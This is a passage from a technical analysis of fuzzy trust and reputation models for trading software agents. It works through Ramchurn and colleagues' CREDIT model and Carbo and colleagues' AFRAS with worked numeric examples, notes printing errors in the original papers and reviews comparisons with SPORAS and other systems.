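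Comparing two agents' words is harder still. Ramchurn and colleagues let all agents share the labels "bad", "average" and "good", but each agent may attach its own meaning to them. For delivery times, one agent's "bad" may be "late" and another's "very late". When the second agent reports "very late", the first translates it as "late", because both correspond to "bad". This translation preserves the label's rank but not the length of the delay. If the first agent's "late" begins at two days and the second's "very late" at five, a parcel that arrives after three days is bad for the first and at worst average for the second. The first agent could then order from a recommended seller and be disappointed, even though the second agent reported honestly.

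Their fuzzy sets lie on a scale of utility, where "good" means that the outcome was worth more to the judging agent than the contract had promised. This makes one agent's labels comparable across delivery times, prices and quality. Comparing labels between agents still requires knowing whether a gain of 0.2 for one is as large as a gain of 0.2 for another.

The order of operations also matters when a fuzzy set combines several agents' meanings. Dubois and colleagues describe two methods: apply "and" or "not" to each agent's own categories and then count, or merge the categories into a fuzzy set first and then apply the operation. If half the witnesses call a seller reliable and half do not, the first method gives "reliable and not reliable" a value of 0, since no witness holds both. The second gives 0.5 if "and" is computed as the minimum. Dubois and colleagues consider the first method more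 faithful to the agents, but it requires each witness's separate judgement.

Agents that have judged the same cases can estimate what each other means by "good". If two agents have both received parcels from the same batch, the first can record which delays the second calls "good" and use those records to estimate the second's membership function, or equally its probability of using the word. Without shared cases, each agent has to assume that the other's "good" resembles its own.

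## Measuring how far an agent met expectations

A buyer must measure how each past deal turned out before it can call a seller "good" or "bad". The 2004 model of Ramchurn and colleagues compares what the seller delivered with what it had agreed to deliver, in units of the buyer's utility. The model applies fuzzy labels only after this comparison, so it is fairly easy to see what they contribute.

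### Stated and unstated expectations

A contract in the model is a list of issues with a value for each, such as a price of £40, delivery in four days and a print quality of 8 out of 10. For every issue $x$ the buyer has a utility function $U_x$, which turns each possible value into a number from 0 to 1. The utility of a whole contract $O$ is a weighted sum,

$$
U(O) = \sum_{x} \omega_x\, U_x(v_x), \qquad \sum_x \omega_x = 1,
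$$

where $v_x$ is the agreed value of issue $x$ and $\omega_x$ is its importance to the buyer. The sum assumes that the issues are independent, so a late parcel costs the buyer the same whether it was cheap or expensive.

Agents may also have expectations that their contract doesn't state. A buyer from a country where shops always gift-wrap their goods may be annoyed by a plain carton, even though nobody mentioned wrapping. Ramchurn and colleagues represent such expectations as rules of the form "if these issues have these values, expect that value for another issue". In their example, a customer who pays £100 for an internet line with a service quality of 8 also expects protection against denial-of-service attacks, which block a connection by flooding it with traffic.

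Some of these rules hold for every agent in the society, some only within a group (British retailers might all accept returns for 14 days), and some come from the institution that hosts the deal, such as an auction site. The buyer collects the conclusions of all the rules its contract triggers and adds them to the written terms. A seller from another group may have different rules, so the two can sign the same contract and expect different things from it.

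A seller can therefore break an expectation it never knew about, and the model lowers the buyer's trust in it just as if it had been unable or unwilling to comply. Ramchurn and colleagues note that a good excuse might justify leaving trust unchanged, but they do not model excuses. Lowering trust is defensible if trust is only a forecast, because a seller that doesn't know the buyer expects gift-wrapping will probably send a carton next time too. But it is a poor basis for blame, and a single message from the buyer might solve the problem.

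Institutional rules work differently because the institution enforces them with a penalty that covers the buyer's loss. The buyer runs no risk on a covered issue, so it leaves that issue out when it calculates trust. It also leaves out past deals in which the issue was covered. Ramchurn's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Negotiation Using Trust and Persuasion* (Ramchurn, 2005), develops the model further and justifies these exclusions on the grounds that a seller shows more about its trustworthiness by delivering on time when nothing forces it to than when it faces a harsh penalty for lateness. But the buyer also discards evidence of failure, even though a seller that delivers late despite a harsh penalty has revealed a good deal about its competence.

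### Satisfaction as a difference in utility

For each remaining issue, the buyer computes

$$
\Delta U_x = U_x(\text{delivered}) - U_x(\text{agreed}),
$$

which lies between −1 and 1. This is the model's measure of satisfaction, with 0 meaning that the seller did exactly what it had agreed to do. Suppose that a delivery after $d$ days is worth $1 - d/20$ to the buyer. An agreed time of four days has utility 0.8. If the parcel takes eight days, its utility is 0.6 and the deviation is −0.2. If it takes two days, the deviation is +0.1.

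These deviations are absolute, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 counts the same as a fall from 0.2 to 0, although the second leaves the buyer with nothing. Ramchurn and colleagues planned to study relative deviations later. The agreed value also limits the score. A seller that promises delivery in four days can gain at most 0.2 and lose up to 0.8, whereas one that promises sixteen days can gain up to 0.8 and lose at most 0.2. Cautious promises make it easier to earn a good record, but the buyer sees such an offer's low utility before signing.

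For each deal, the buyer records the contract, the outcome, the date, and the rules and its own utility function at the time. Storing the outcome itself, and not just a score, lets the buyer revalue old deals when its preferences change. For instance, a travel package may be worth more to the buyer in summer than in winter.

### From past deals to an interval

A seller can earn trust on small orders and then cheat on a large one, as Ramchurn and colleagues illustrate with eBay. Their buyer therefore uses only past deals that resemble the one it is considering. A similarity function scores identical values 1 and differing values lower, and the similarity of two contracts is a weighted sum of these scores over their issues. A past deal counts if the contract as a whole and the agreed value of the issue in question are both similar enough, but Ramchurn and colleagues do not specify a threshold.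 A stricter threshold protects the buyer better but leaves fewer deals to learn from.

Suppose that 16 orders from a seller pass the filter, and that their deviations on delivery have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of 0.2. The first of two proposed methods takes the 95% confidence interval of the mean under a normal approximation:

$$
[d_1, d_2] = \overline{\Delta U} \pm \frac{1.96\,\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} = -0.2 \pm \frac{1.96 \times 0.2}{4} \approx [-0.3,\ -0.1].
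$$

This interval describes the seller's average outcome, not the outcome of its next delivery. The same figures fit a seller that, much like courier Q, delivers as agreed on half of its orders and causes the buyer a loss of 0.4 on the other half. Neither outcome, 0 or −0.4, lies in the interval. After 100 such orders the interval would shrink to about $[-0.24, -0.16]$, and a buyer who used it to predict the next delivery would expect to lose at most 0.24, even though it loses 0.4 on half of its orders.

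The 2004 paper describes this interval as if the next deviation would fall inside it with probability 0.95. In the 2003 version of the model, Ramchurn and colleagues asked for an interval that does have this property. For the erratic seller, it would have to reach from −0.4 to 0. The 2003 definition suits a buyer that wants to know how badly one order could go, while the 2004 definition suits a buyer that places many small orders and cares only about the total.

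The second method gives recent deals more weight. If deal $i$ took place at time $\tau_i$, the present time is $\tau$, and $s_i$ is the similarity of the deal to the current one, then

$$
d_1 = \sum_i w_i\, \Delta U_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{s_i \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau_i}{\tau}\right)}{\sum_j s_j \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau_j}{\tau}\right)}.
$$

Suppose that three equally similar orders on days 20, 50 and 90 had deviations of −0.4, −0.2 and 0, and that today is day 100. The sines are about 0.31, 0.71 and 0.99, so the weighted mean is −0.13, compared with a plain mean of −0.2. The seller gets some credit for its improvement. (The printed formula subtracts the delivered utility from the agreed one, which contradicts the paper's own definition of a deviation and would turn every loss into a gain.)

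The second method sets the other end, $d_2$, to any value that fully belongs to the label being considered. This makes $d_2$ irrelevant to the next step, so the result depends only on the weighted mean. The buyer then learns nothing about how much the seller's performance varies.

### From the interval to labels and back

The fuzzy sets for "bad", "average" and "good" come in at this point. Suppose that, on the scale of deviations from −1 to 1,

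- "bad" has membership 1 up to −0.5 and falls to 0 at 0;
- "average" is a triangle that rises from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at 0 and falls back to 0 at 0.5;
- "good" rises from 0 at 0 to 1 at 0.5 and stays there.

The buyer's confidence in a label $L$ is the smaller of the label's memberships at the two ends of the interval:

$$
C(x, L) = \min\big(\mu_L(d_1),\ \mu_L(d_2)\big).
$$

Each confidence level then defines a cut of its label. For the interval $[-0.3, -0.1]$ the numbers are as follows.

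| Label | Membership at −0.3 | Membership at −0.1 | Confidence | Cut at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 to −0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Good | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 |

The deviations that lie in all three cuts run from −0.3 to −0.1. The buyer takes this range, called $E$ below, as what it should expect from the seller. Its greatest expected loss is 0.3, and trust is 1 minus that loss:

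$$
T = \min(1,\ 1 + \inf E) = 1 - 0.3 = 0.7,
$$

where $\inf E$ is the lower end of the range. A seller that always matches or exceeds its promises gets a trust of 1.

The 2004 paper prints this step incorrectly. It defines the loss as the upper end of the range, $\sup E$, and trust as $\min(1, 1 - \sup E)$. In the example the upper end is −0.1, so the formula gives $\min(1, 1.1) = 1$, which is full trust in a seller that regularly falls short. It also gives good sellers too little trust. The paper's own illustration has a seller with confidence levels of 0.6 for "good", 0.25 for "average" and 0 for "bad", and the figure puts its expected deviations between about 0.4 and 0.7. The formula would give this seller a trust of 0.3, although it beats its promises every time.

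The mistake probably arose in revision. In 2003 Ramchurn and colleagues defined the loss as agreed utility minus delivered utility, so the greatest loss was the upper end. The 2004 version reversed the subtraction but kept the rest. Ramchurn corrected the formula in the text of his book, but the algorithm printed there still uses the old direction.

### What the labels add

In the worked example, the buyer translated the interval from −0.3 to −0.1 into three confidence levels and then back into the same interval. It could have read the loss of 0.3 directly from $d_1$. A buyer that relies only on its own experience gains no new information from the labels.

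The labels can also lose information, because the range recovered from them may be wider than the original interval. It always contains the original interval, since both ends of that interval belong to each label to at least the confidence level and none of these labels has a gap in its cuts. For example, if the seller's deviations lie between −0.1 and 0.3, the confidence levels are 0 for "bad", 0.4 for "average" and 0 for "good". Only "average" restricts the range, and its cut runs from −0.3 to 0.3. Trust falls from 0.9 to 0.7 because the wider range includes losses that the buyer has no reason to expect.

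Worse, a small change in an interval can make trust jump. An interval from −0.49 to −0.3 gives a trust of 0.51. If its lower end moves to −0.51, confidence in "average" drops to 0, nothing limits the range from below, and trust falls to 0. These faults come from the shapes in the example, not from fuzzy sets in general. Two labels that slope evenly across the whole scale, one falling from 1 at −1 to 0 at 1 and the other rising, would return every interval unchanged. A designer who wants to use the three familiar words needs to check how their shapes affect the results.

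Ramchurn gives two reasons for using labels. Labels such as "delivers late" let a designer specify an agent at a higher level than probabilities do. They also let agents with different standards exchange judgements, as in the earlier example of "late" and "very late".

This works only if the agents agree on what the shared labels mean on the utility scale, as Ramchurn and colleagues acknowledge in a note. But agents that agree on this could just as well send each other the interval, such as "between −0.3 and −0.1", which is shorter than three confidence levels and at least as informative. The labels are more clearly useful when a report comes from a person, or from a program that stores only words, because there is no interval to send.

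### Reports from witnesses

Witnesses send the buyer their confidence levels for each label. To work out the seller's reputation, the buyer sorts the witnesses by the group they belong to, takes the lowest level within each group, and adds up the results with a weight for each group:

$$
Rep(x, L) = \sum_{G} w_G \, \min_{c \in G} C_c(x, L).
$$

Here $C_c(x, L)$ is the level that witness $c$ reports. The paper doesn't require the weights to add up to 1, but their sum can't exceed 1 if reputation is to stay between 0 and 1.

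Taking the minimum expresses doubt about the forecast rather than pessimism about the seller. Suppose that one witness found deviations between −0.3 and −0.1, and another in the same group found deviations between 0.1 and 0.3. The first reports 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for "bad", "average" and "good", and the second reports 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The minima are 0, 0.4 and 0, which correspond to a range from −0.3 to 0.3 that covers both witnesses' experiences.

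Taking the minimum also lets one witness reduce a whole group's levels to 0 by reporting 0 for all three labels, however many others have given precise and honest reports. A dishonest rival of the seller could do this without losing anything. Ramchurn and colleagues accept that witnesses may lie, and their only remedy is for the buyer to rely on its own experience once it has enough.

A group's weight depends on its power over other groups. The paper assumes that legal institutions and governments are more credible than small companies or private individuals. It takes the idea of witness reputation from REGRET, an earlier model by Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra, but bases the weights on power instead of the buyer's trust in each witness. Power is a questionable substitute because a ministry may have ordered from the seller only once, and on special terms, while fifty small firms order every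 week.

The printed sum also leaves out the buyer's own group, and the paper gives no reason for this. Agents in that group share the buyer's unwritten rules, so they would be the most likely to notice missing gift wrapping. Ramchurn later dropped the formula from the main account of the model and instead assumed that reputation values were available.

### Blending confidence with reputation

As a buyer gains experience of a seller, it shifts its reliance from others to itself:

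$$
CR(x, L) = \kappa\, C(x, L) + (1 - \kappa)\, Rep(x, L), \qquad \kappa = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{n}{\theta}\right).
$$

Here $n$ is the number of completed deals with the seller, and $\theta$ is the number after which the buyer ignores reputation altogether. Both the 2003 and 2004 papers print "max" in place of "min", but Ramchurn prints "min" in the book. With "max", $\kappa$ would be 1 before the first deal, so reputation would have no weight when the buyer needs it most. After $2\theta$ deals, $\kappa$ would be 2, and reputation would have a weight of −1.

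The buyer then takes the cuts at the blended levels and intersects them as before, but the labels can contradict each other. Suppose the buyer's own levels for "bad", "average" and "good" are still 0.2, 0.4 and 0, while the witnesses found deviations between 0.2 and 0.3, which gives reputations of 0, 0.4 and 0.4. With 16 completed deals and $\theta = 20$, $\kappa$ is 0.8 and the blended levels are 0.16, 0.4 and 0.08. "Bad" at 0.16 requires a deviation of −0.08 or less, and "good" at 0.08 requires one of 0.04 or more, so no deviation satisfies both.

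Ramchurn and colleagues fix this by dropping labels, lowest level first, until some deviation fits all the labels that remain. In the example, the buyer drops "good". The range becomes −0.3 to −0.08, and the witnesses' reports leave trust unchanged at 0.7.

If the buyer is less sure of itself and sets $\theta$ at 32, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the levels are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. "Bad" is now the lowest, and without it the range is 0.1 to 0.3 and trust is 1. At $\kappa = 2/3$, a tiny difference in the weight the buyer gives its own experience moves trust from 1 to 0.7. The repair therefore gives one value or the other, where a blend should produce a compromise.

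Averaging would avoid the jump if the buyer averaged intervals instead of cuts. Ramchurn decided against averaging the conflicting ranges because the result could be too wide to be useful. This is true of the cuts, and in the example with $\kappa = 0.8$ the average of the three runs from −0.42 to 0.41. But if the witnesses had sent their interval, the buyer could have averaged it with its own, end by end, which gives −0.2 to −0.02 and a trust of 0.8. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the same method gives −0.05 to 0.1 and a trust of 0.95. Such an average is never wider than the wider of the two intervals, and it changes gradually with $\kappa$, so the difficulty comes from sending labels instead of intervals.

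The result of the repair also depends on which description of it a programmer follows. The algorithm in Ramchurn's book drops the label with the lowest reputation rather than the one with the lowest blended level. In the example with $\kappa = 0.8$, it would drop "bad", so trust would be 1 instead of 0.7.

### How trust changes the next contract

Trust in a seller for a whole contract is a weighted mean of the trust in that seller on each of the contract's issues. If delivery has a trust of 0.7 and half the weight, and price and quality both have a trust of 1, the result is 0.85. The buyer can rank sellers by this number. As with any mean, good results on several issues can hide a serious weakness on one.

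Most trust models of the time were used only to choose a partner, but in this one the buyer also uses what it has learned when it negotiates. Suppose the buyer needs a parcel within 15 days. The seller's expected loss of 0.1 to 0.3 on delivery corresponds to a delay of two to six days, because each day of delay adds 0.05 to the loss. A parcel promised for day 9 may therefore come as late as day 15, so the buyer should accept a promised time of nine days at most. If the seller insists on ten days, there is no deal. The buyer needs no minimum level of trust for this decision, because the range of acceptable promises shrinks and eventually disappears as the expected loss grows.

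Using the range in this way keeps information that the trust value loses, because the trust value depends only on the worst case. A trust of 0 can mean that the buyer knows the seller will deliver nothing of value, or that the buyer knows nothing about the seller, in which case the expected deviations run from −1 to 1.

Trust also determines how much the parties write into the contract. An unstated expectation depends on the terms that trigger it, such as the price and service quality of the internet line. If the buyer's trust in the seller on those terms is above a threshold, the buyer saves time by leaving the expectation unstated. Otherwise, the buyer adds it to the contract. For example, a buyer that doubts a product's quality might insist on a recognised safety mark. Newcomers therefore face long negotiations, which become shorter as they earn trust.

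An extra contract clause helps when the seller didn't know what the buyer expected. It helps much less when the seller breaks promises deliberately, because that seller can break the new promise too, unless an institution enforces it. The model treats both sellers the same because it doesn't record why the earlier expectation wasn't met.

Ramchurn adds a harsher option, in which the buyer withholds part of its side of the bargain, perhaps by paying late, to offset the loss it expects. He warns that two agents with trust models could retaliate in turn until they stop dealing with each other.

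### Simulations of the model

The 2004 paper reports no simulations and leaves them to future work. In 2003, Ramchurn and colleagues had said they lacked time for them. The model was first tested in Ramchurn's book, where it is called CREDIT. In these tests, customers buy internet bandwidth from providers. The two sides negotiate over price, capacity, payment date and security, and each can cheat on the terms it controls.

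One set of runs paired an honest provider with a customer that cheated as much as possible on every term. The customer began with a perfect reputation, and the provider gave reputation some weight until it had completed 50 deals. The provider went through 39 bad deals before the range of acceptable terms closed. That number fell to 32 when the customer's initial trust was about 0.96, and to 11 when it was 0.91. The model does stop a persistent cheat, but a cheat with an undeserved good reputation can exploit the provider many times first.

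The rules about unstated terms had a smaller effect. When both sides trusted each other enough to leave service quality and usage out of the negotiation, they needed 3.08 offers on average to reach agreement, compared with 3.47 when they negotiated over those terms too. The average utility of the agreements hardly changed.

Ramchurn also compared the model with two others. One was an update rule from Witkowski, Artikis and Pitt (2001), which here cut trust by a quarter after every defection. The other, following Marsh, multiplied trust by the utility of the issue. The cheating partners worsened each term by up to a fixed fraction of its possible range, and the table gives the number of agreements before the honest agent stopped dealing with them.

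| Largest shortfall, as a share of the range | CREDIT | Witkowski rule | Marsh rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no stop | 13 | no stop |
| 40% | no stop | 13 | no stop |
| 60% | 42 | 13 | no stop |
| 80% | 39 | 13 | no stop |
| 90% | 39 | 13 | no stop |

CREDIT was the only one of the three to distinguish between small and large shortfalls. When partners fell short by up to 40%, it moved the agreed terms enough to keep the deals worthwhile. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Witkowski rule, which originally treated a partial shortfall as partial cooperation and raised trust after it. Ramchurn found this irrational and removed it, so the rule he tested treated small and large shortfalls alike.

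These results support measuring satisfaction by degrees, which the model does before it applies any fuzzy sets. They provide little evidence about whether the labels help. Every agent in the simulations had the same fuzzy sets, and Ramchurn set the reputation values by hand, so no agent had to interpret a report from another agent with different standards. He also didn't test a version of CREDIT that took the loss directly from the interval, which would have shown whether the labels improved any decision.

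## Updating a fuzzy reputation after each interaction

In the model of Ramchurn and colleagues, a buyer stores a record of every past deal and recalculates its trust from those records each time. AFRAS needs far less storage, because the buyer moves the four corners of a merchant's trapezoid after each order and can then discard the record of the order. Carbo and colleagues gave each agent a single reputation, instead of separate ones for delivery and price, and it covers the agent's conduct as seller, buyer and adviser.

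### The update rule

After an order, the buyer rates its satisfaction $S_i$, which is also a trapezoid. If $R_{i-1}$ is the merchant's reputation before the order, the new reputation is

$$
R_i = \frac{F\,R_{i-1} + (2-F)\,S_i}{2}.
$$

The number $F$, which Carbo and colleagues call remembrance, sets how much the old reputation counts. If $F$ is 0, the latest rating replaces the old reputation. If $F$ is 1, the two count equally.

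The buyer then compares the old reputation, which served as its prediction, with the outcome. Their overlap $\Delta$ is 1 if the outcome fits the prediction and 0 if the two sets have no values in common. The overlap changes both the remembrance and the shape of the trapezoid:

$$
F_{\text{new}} = \frac{F + \Delta}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = \Delta\, r + (1-\Delta)\, s.
$$

Here $r$ is the outer corner of the new reputation on the side nearest the outcome, and $s$ is the same corner of the satisfaction set. The second formula makes that side less steep when the outcome was a surprise.

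Suppose that $F$ is 0.8, a merchant's reputation is $(50, 55, 65, 70)$, and an order turns out badly, with satisfaction $(20, 24, 24, 28)$. The old reputation gets a weight of 0.4 and the new rating 0.6, so the left corner becomes $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 20 = 32$. Applying the same weights to the other corners gives $(32, 36.4, 40.4, 44.8)$. The prediction and the outcome do not overlap, so $\Delta$ is 0, the left corner drops further to 20, and $F$ falls to 0.4. The buyer stores $(20, 36.4, 40.4, 44.8)$ as the merchant's new reputation.

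If the next order is equally bad, the old reputation has a weight of only 0.2, and the trapezoid becomes about $(20, 26.5, 27.3, 31.4)$. This time the outcome lies within the buyer's stored range, because the first bad order stretched the left side down to 20. Without the stretch, the second bad order would have been another complete surprise.

Working corner by corner is exact here, because multiplying a trapezoid by an ordinary number or adding two trapezoids gives another trapezoid. Multiplying two trapezoids does not, and *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) notes that its own trapezoidal model has to approximate the product. For example, squaring the triangle $(1, 2, 2, 3)$ gives a curved left side, whose cut at 0.5 starts at 2.25, while a straight side from 1 to 4 would put it at 2.5. AFRAS avoids this problem because its weights are crisp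 (ordinary numbers), but a version with a fuzzy remembrance would have it at every order.

The 2002 paper gives no formula for $\Delta$ and describes the overlap only as the "support" of the match between the two sets, so two programs that follow the description can learn at different speeds. Any sensible measure gives 0 when the sets are far apart, but results can differ when they partly overlap. After the second bad order above, the outcome's whole range, 20 to 28, lies inside the predicted range, 20 to 44.8. Measuring the share of the outcome that the prediction covers gives $\Delta = 1$, and $F$ rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Dividing the shared range by the combined range gives $8/24.8$, or about 0.32, and $F$ falls to 0.36.

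### How much of the past the buyer remembers

A new agent starts with $F$ at 0. Each perfect prediction halves the distance between $F$ and 1, so $F$ goes through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 but never reaches 1. The weight of the old reputation is $F/2$, which stays below one half, so the latest rating always counts for more than all earlier ratings combined. The update formula would allow $F$ to be as high as 2, at which value a reputation would never change, but the rule for $F$ keeps it below 1.

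Even with $F$ close to 1, the last four ratings carry about 94% of the weight. If a buyer has placed 500 satisfactory orders with a merchant, one bad order will still move its opinion of the merchant more than halfway to bad.

Carbo and colleagues wanted the buyer to become more cautious after a disappointment, as a person would. They therefore gave each buyer a single remembrance value for all merchants, so a bad surprise from one merchant makes the buyer rely less on its history with all the others. They acknowledge that a separate value for each merchant would probably have given better predictions, but the shared value requires less storage.

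The formula does not quite match this motivation. The overlap measures how far the outcome was from the prediction, not whether it was better or worse, so a pleasant surprise lowers remembrance as much as a disappointment. A merchant can therefore repair its reputation as fast as it lost it. Suppose a merchant's reputation has fallen to 24 and it then delivers two orders rated 80. Each order closes more than half of the remaining gap, so the reputation rises above 66 before the merchant cheats again.

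A low overlap can also mean either that the merchant has changed or that it has always been erratic, like courier Q in the earlier example. The buyer should forget the old ratings if the merchant has changed, but average over more ratings if it has always been erratic, because no single rating is a good guide. AFRAS gives old ratings less weight in both cases.

### How much of this is fuzzy?

Programmers often track a changing quantity with an exponential average, which moves the current estimate a set fraction of the way to each new value. The first step of AFRAS does this separately for each of the four corners, using the same weights for all of them. In the example, the middle of the flat top moves from 60 to 38.4 and then to 26.88. A program that stored reputation as a single number would get the same results if it started at 60, received two ratings of 24 and used the same weights.

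The stretch doesn't directly affect this comparison, because Carbo and colleagues measured prediction errors from the middle of the flat top, and the stretch moves only an outer corner. The fuzzy shapes can affect a later prediction only by changing the overlap and hence $F$. Since $F$ lies between 0 and 1, they can change the weight of the latest rating only between 0.5 and 1.

A crisp program could also adjust its weight. It might compare the rating with the prediction, treat a difference of 5 points as a match and one of 30 as a complete surprise, and update $F$ as before. Carbo and Molina-Lopez later built a crisp copy of AFRAS that replaced overlaps with simple differences, and found no significant difference in how much the two agents earned. The crisp program would lack the trapezoid's width, which helps only if the buyer uses it.

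Reacting quickly makes a reputation less steady when ratings are noisy. If each rating varies randomly around a merchant's true quality, an exponential average that gives half its weight to the latest rating is only as steady as a plain average of three ratings, no matter how many orders the buyer has placed. AFRAS can approach that steadiness but not exceed it.

An exponential average also lags behind a steady decline. If a merchant gets worse by 5 points with every order, AFRAS's predictions will stay between 5 and 10 points too high. An alpha-beta filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, avoids most of this lag by estimating the rate of change as well as the current level. *Convergence of agent reputation with alpha-beta filtering vs a fuzzy system* (Carbo, Garcia and Molina, 2005), from the group that developed AFRAS, compared how fast the two methods' predictions approached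 the providers' real behaviour. Because the filter uses no fuzzy sets, such comparisons separate the choice of estimator from the choice of representation better than a test against another reputation system does.

### The test against SPORAS

Giorgos Zacharia and Pattie Maes designed SPORAS as a reputation service for loosely connected online communities. In the form that Carbo and colleagues used, a merchant's reputation $R$ changes after a rating $W_i$ by

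$$
R_i = R_{i-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,\varphi(R_{i-1})\,(W_i - R_{i-1}), \qquad \varphi(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R-D)/s}},
$$

where $n$ is the effective number of ratings and $D$ is the highest possible reputation, here 100. The factor $\varphi$ protects merchants with very high reputations from sudden changes, and the constant $s$ sets how abruptly this protection begins.

Both models received the same data. One buyer placed 120 orders with 10 merchants, choosing a merchant at random each time. Every merchant had a fixed true quality, and its ratings varied around that quality with a standard deviation of 3.33 points. All reputations started at 10. These tests left out recommendations, and Carbo and colleagues note that without them both models are "just simple machine-learning algorithms".

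In the first test, the merchants did not change. The average prediction error fell steadily for both models, and AFRAS was slightly more accurate, but Carbo and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. The test could hardly have produced a large difference. The first prediction for each merchant is always 10, whatever the rule, so it misses by 41 points on average if the merchants' true qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. After that, each merchant's ratings vary so little that almost any rule predicts them well. A buyer that knew every merchant's true quality would still miss by about 2.7 points on average, and one that remembered only each merchant's last rating would miss by about 3.8.

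In the second test, one merchant's ratings dropped from 80 to 24 at the buyer's 40th order across all merchants. AFRAS detected the change sooner, and Carbo and colleagues judged its advantage substantial over the last two thirds of the run. They report similar results with other numbers of merchants and orders, other starting reputations and other merchant behaviour.

The weights alone can explain this result. A merchant chosen at random one time in ten receives about four orders before the change and eight after it. The table shows such a merchant's reputation under two crisp rules. The first is an exponential average that puts half its weight on the latest rating, which is the slowest AFRAS can react. The second is a plain average of all the merchant's ratings, which is roughly how SPORAS behaves if $n$ counts the ratings so far.

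| Bad orders since the change | Half-weight average | Plain average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 52 | 69 |
| 2 | 38 | 61 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 52 |
| 8 | 24 | 43 |

Protecting high reputations adds little to the delay. Zacharia and Maes's constant keeps $\varphi$ above 0.9 for reputations below 75, so $\varphi$ is at least 0.85 at 80. SPORAS is slow mainly because each new rating counts for less as ratings accumulate. Carbo and colleagues attribute their result to the two features that slow SPORAS and to the extra weight AFRAS gives recent ratings after a disappointment. They don't mention the fuzzy representation in their explanation.

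Even the changing remembrance probably contributed little. The first bad order from the dishonest merchant cut $F$ to about half its value or less, but the buyer then placed about nine orders with steady merchants before returning to the dishonest one. Five fully accurate predictions are enough to raise $F$ from 0.5 to above 0.98, so the second bad order would have had little more than half the weight. Partial overlaps would slow this recovery. Carbo and colleagues noticed the effect and say that the steady merchants distort the predictions about the dishonest one.

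A fairer test of the fuzzy part would give the crisp model the same weights as AFRAS. It would also include honest merchants with much noisier results, whose quality is harder to estimate when old ratings are forgotten quickly. With a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 3.33, and ignoring the ends of the scale, even a buyer that knew the true quality would be off by about 16 points on average. The average error would be about 17 points using the plain mean of ten ratings and at least 18 using AFRAS, rising to as much as 23 if repeated surprises kept $F$ near 0.

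### The wider comparison of 2003

*Trust Management Through Fuzzy Reputation* extended the comparison to eBay, Bizrate, SPORAS and REGRET, with merchants that changed their behaviour to different degrees. It describes the fuzzy model's results as "excellent".

The four rivals differ greatly in how hard they are to beat. Sabater, one of the two designers of REGRET, describes eBay's reputation score in a 2003 doctoral thesis as the sum of ratings of +1, 0 and −1 over six months. A merchant with forty good ratings and then eight bad ones would score 32, higher than an honest merchant with twenty good ratings. The sum was never meant to forecast the next order, so a forecasting model should beat it easily. REGRET is harder to beat because it gives recent ratings more weight, although its weights are fixed and those of AFRAS change with the latest surprise.

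These experiments belong to a small group of related tests. Zacharia devised the first ones, which measure how fast a reputation converges and how long a merchant can exploit a good one. Sabater and Carles Sierra reused them to compare REGRET with SPORAS and with the reputation system of Amazon Auctions. Carbo and colleagues then added recommendations and coalitions between sellers and buyers. Sabater valued that several groups had used the same tests, which was rare at the time, but considered the tests "far from a real test-bed" because they cover so few situations. One of the two original tests covers the situation that best suits AFRAS, in which a reliable merchant suddenly turns bad.

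### What the width records

Carbo and colleagues wanted the trapezoid to show how regular the merchant is and how reliable the buyer's estimate is, as well as the merchant's quality. In principle, its four numbers can do this, since the flat top could show the usual range of the merchant's results and the slopes could show the buyer's doubt about that range. Carbo and Molina-Lopez interpret the steepness of the sides as reliability.

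The update rule does not separate irregular results from lack of evidence. If the buyer's ratings are triangles, as in the example, the flat top shrinks by more than half with every order. It went from 10 points wide to 4 and then to 0.8 while the merchant's results moved from around 60 to 24. The flat top therefore cannot show how much a merchant's results vary between orders, which leaves only the outer corners to represent both irregularity and lack of evidence.

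The widths of fuzzy reputations do not express irregularity consistently. Suppose a merchant alternates between orders rated $(76, 80, 80, 84)$ and $(20, 24, 24, 28)$. If the buyer deals with no other merchant, every prediction fails and $F$ stays at 0. Each rating completely replaces the last, so the reputation is always 8 points wide. Such a narrow set is usually interpreted as a reliable estimate, yet the next outcome is always 56 points away.

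If the buyer also deals with many steady merchants that keep $F$ close to 1, the alternating merchant's reputation settles at about $(20, 42.7, 42.7, 56)$ after each bad order and $(48, 61.3, 61.3, 84)$ after each good one. The sets are now 36 points wide, so the buyer can at least see that something is wrong, but the next order always falls outside the current set. The alternating merchant behaves the same with or without the steady merchants, so the difference in width comes entirely from the other merchants' behaviour.

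The width is also a poor measure of how much evidence the buyer has. When $F$ is 0, a first order rated $(76, 80, 80, 84)$ gives the merchant that reputation, and a hundred more orders with the same rating leave it unchanged. In the SPORAS comparison, merchants that the buyer had never used started at roughly $(9, 10, 10, 11)$, with sides only 1 point wide. Under the model's own interpretation, this means the buyer was almost certain that these merchants were bad.

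A designer could start strangers at $(0, 0, 100, 100)$ instead, which would represent ignorance much better. The old trapezoid loses more than half its influence with each order, so after five orders this starting width would add at most 3 points to the reputation. The width would then reflect little evidence at first and surprises later, and the buyer could not tell which from the trapezoid. This start also causes a problem with remembrance. A prediction that allows every outcome can never be wrong, so if $\Delta$ is the share of the outcome that the prediction covers, the first order from a stranger counts as a perfect prediction and raises $F$.

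A fuzzy reputation can be wide because evidence is scant or because the merchant behaves erratically. A small trial order or a question to another agent can narrow it if evidence is scant, but if the behaviour is erratic, the buyer should either avoid the merchant or allow for bad results. REGRET and SPORAS both measure reliability separately from reputation, and SPORAS bases its measure on the standard deviation of reputation values. For AFRAS, the simplest fix would be to store the number of orders placed with each merchant beside the four corners of its fuzzy reputation.

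## Combining reports from other agents

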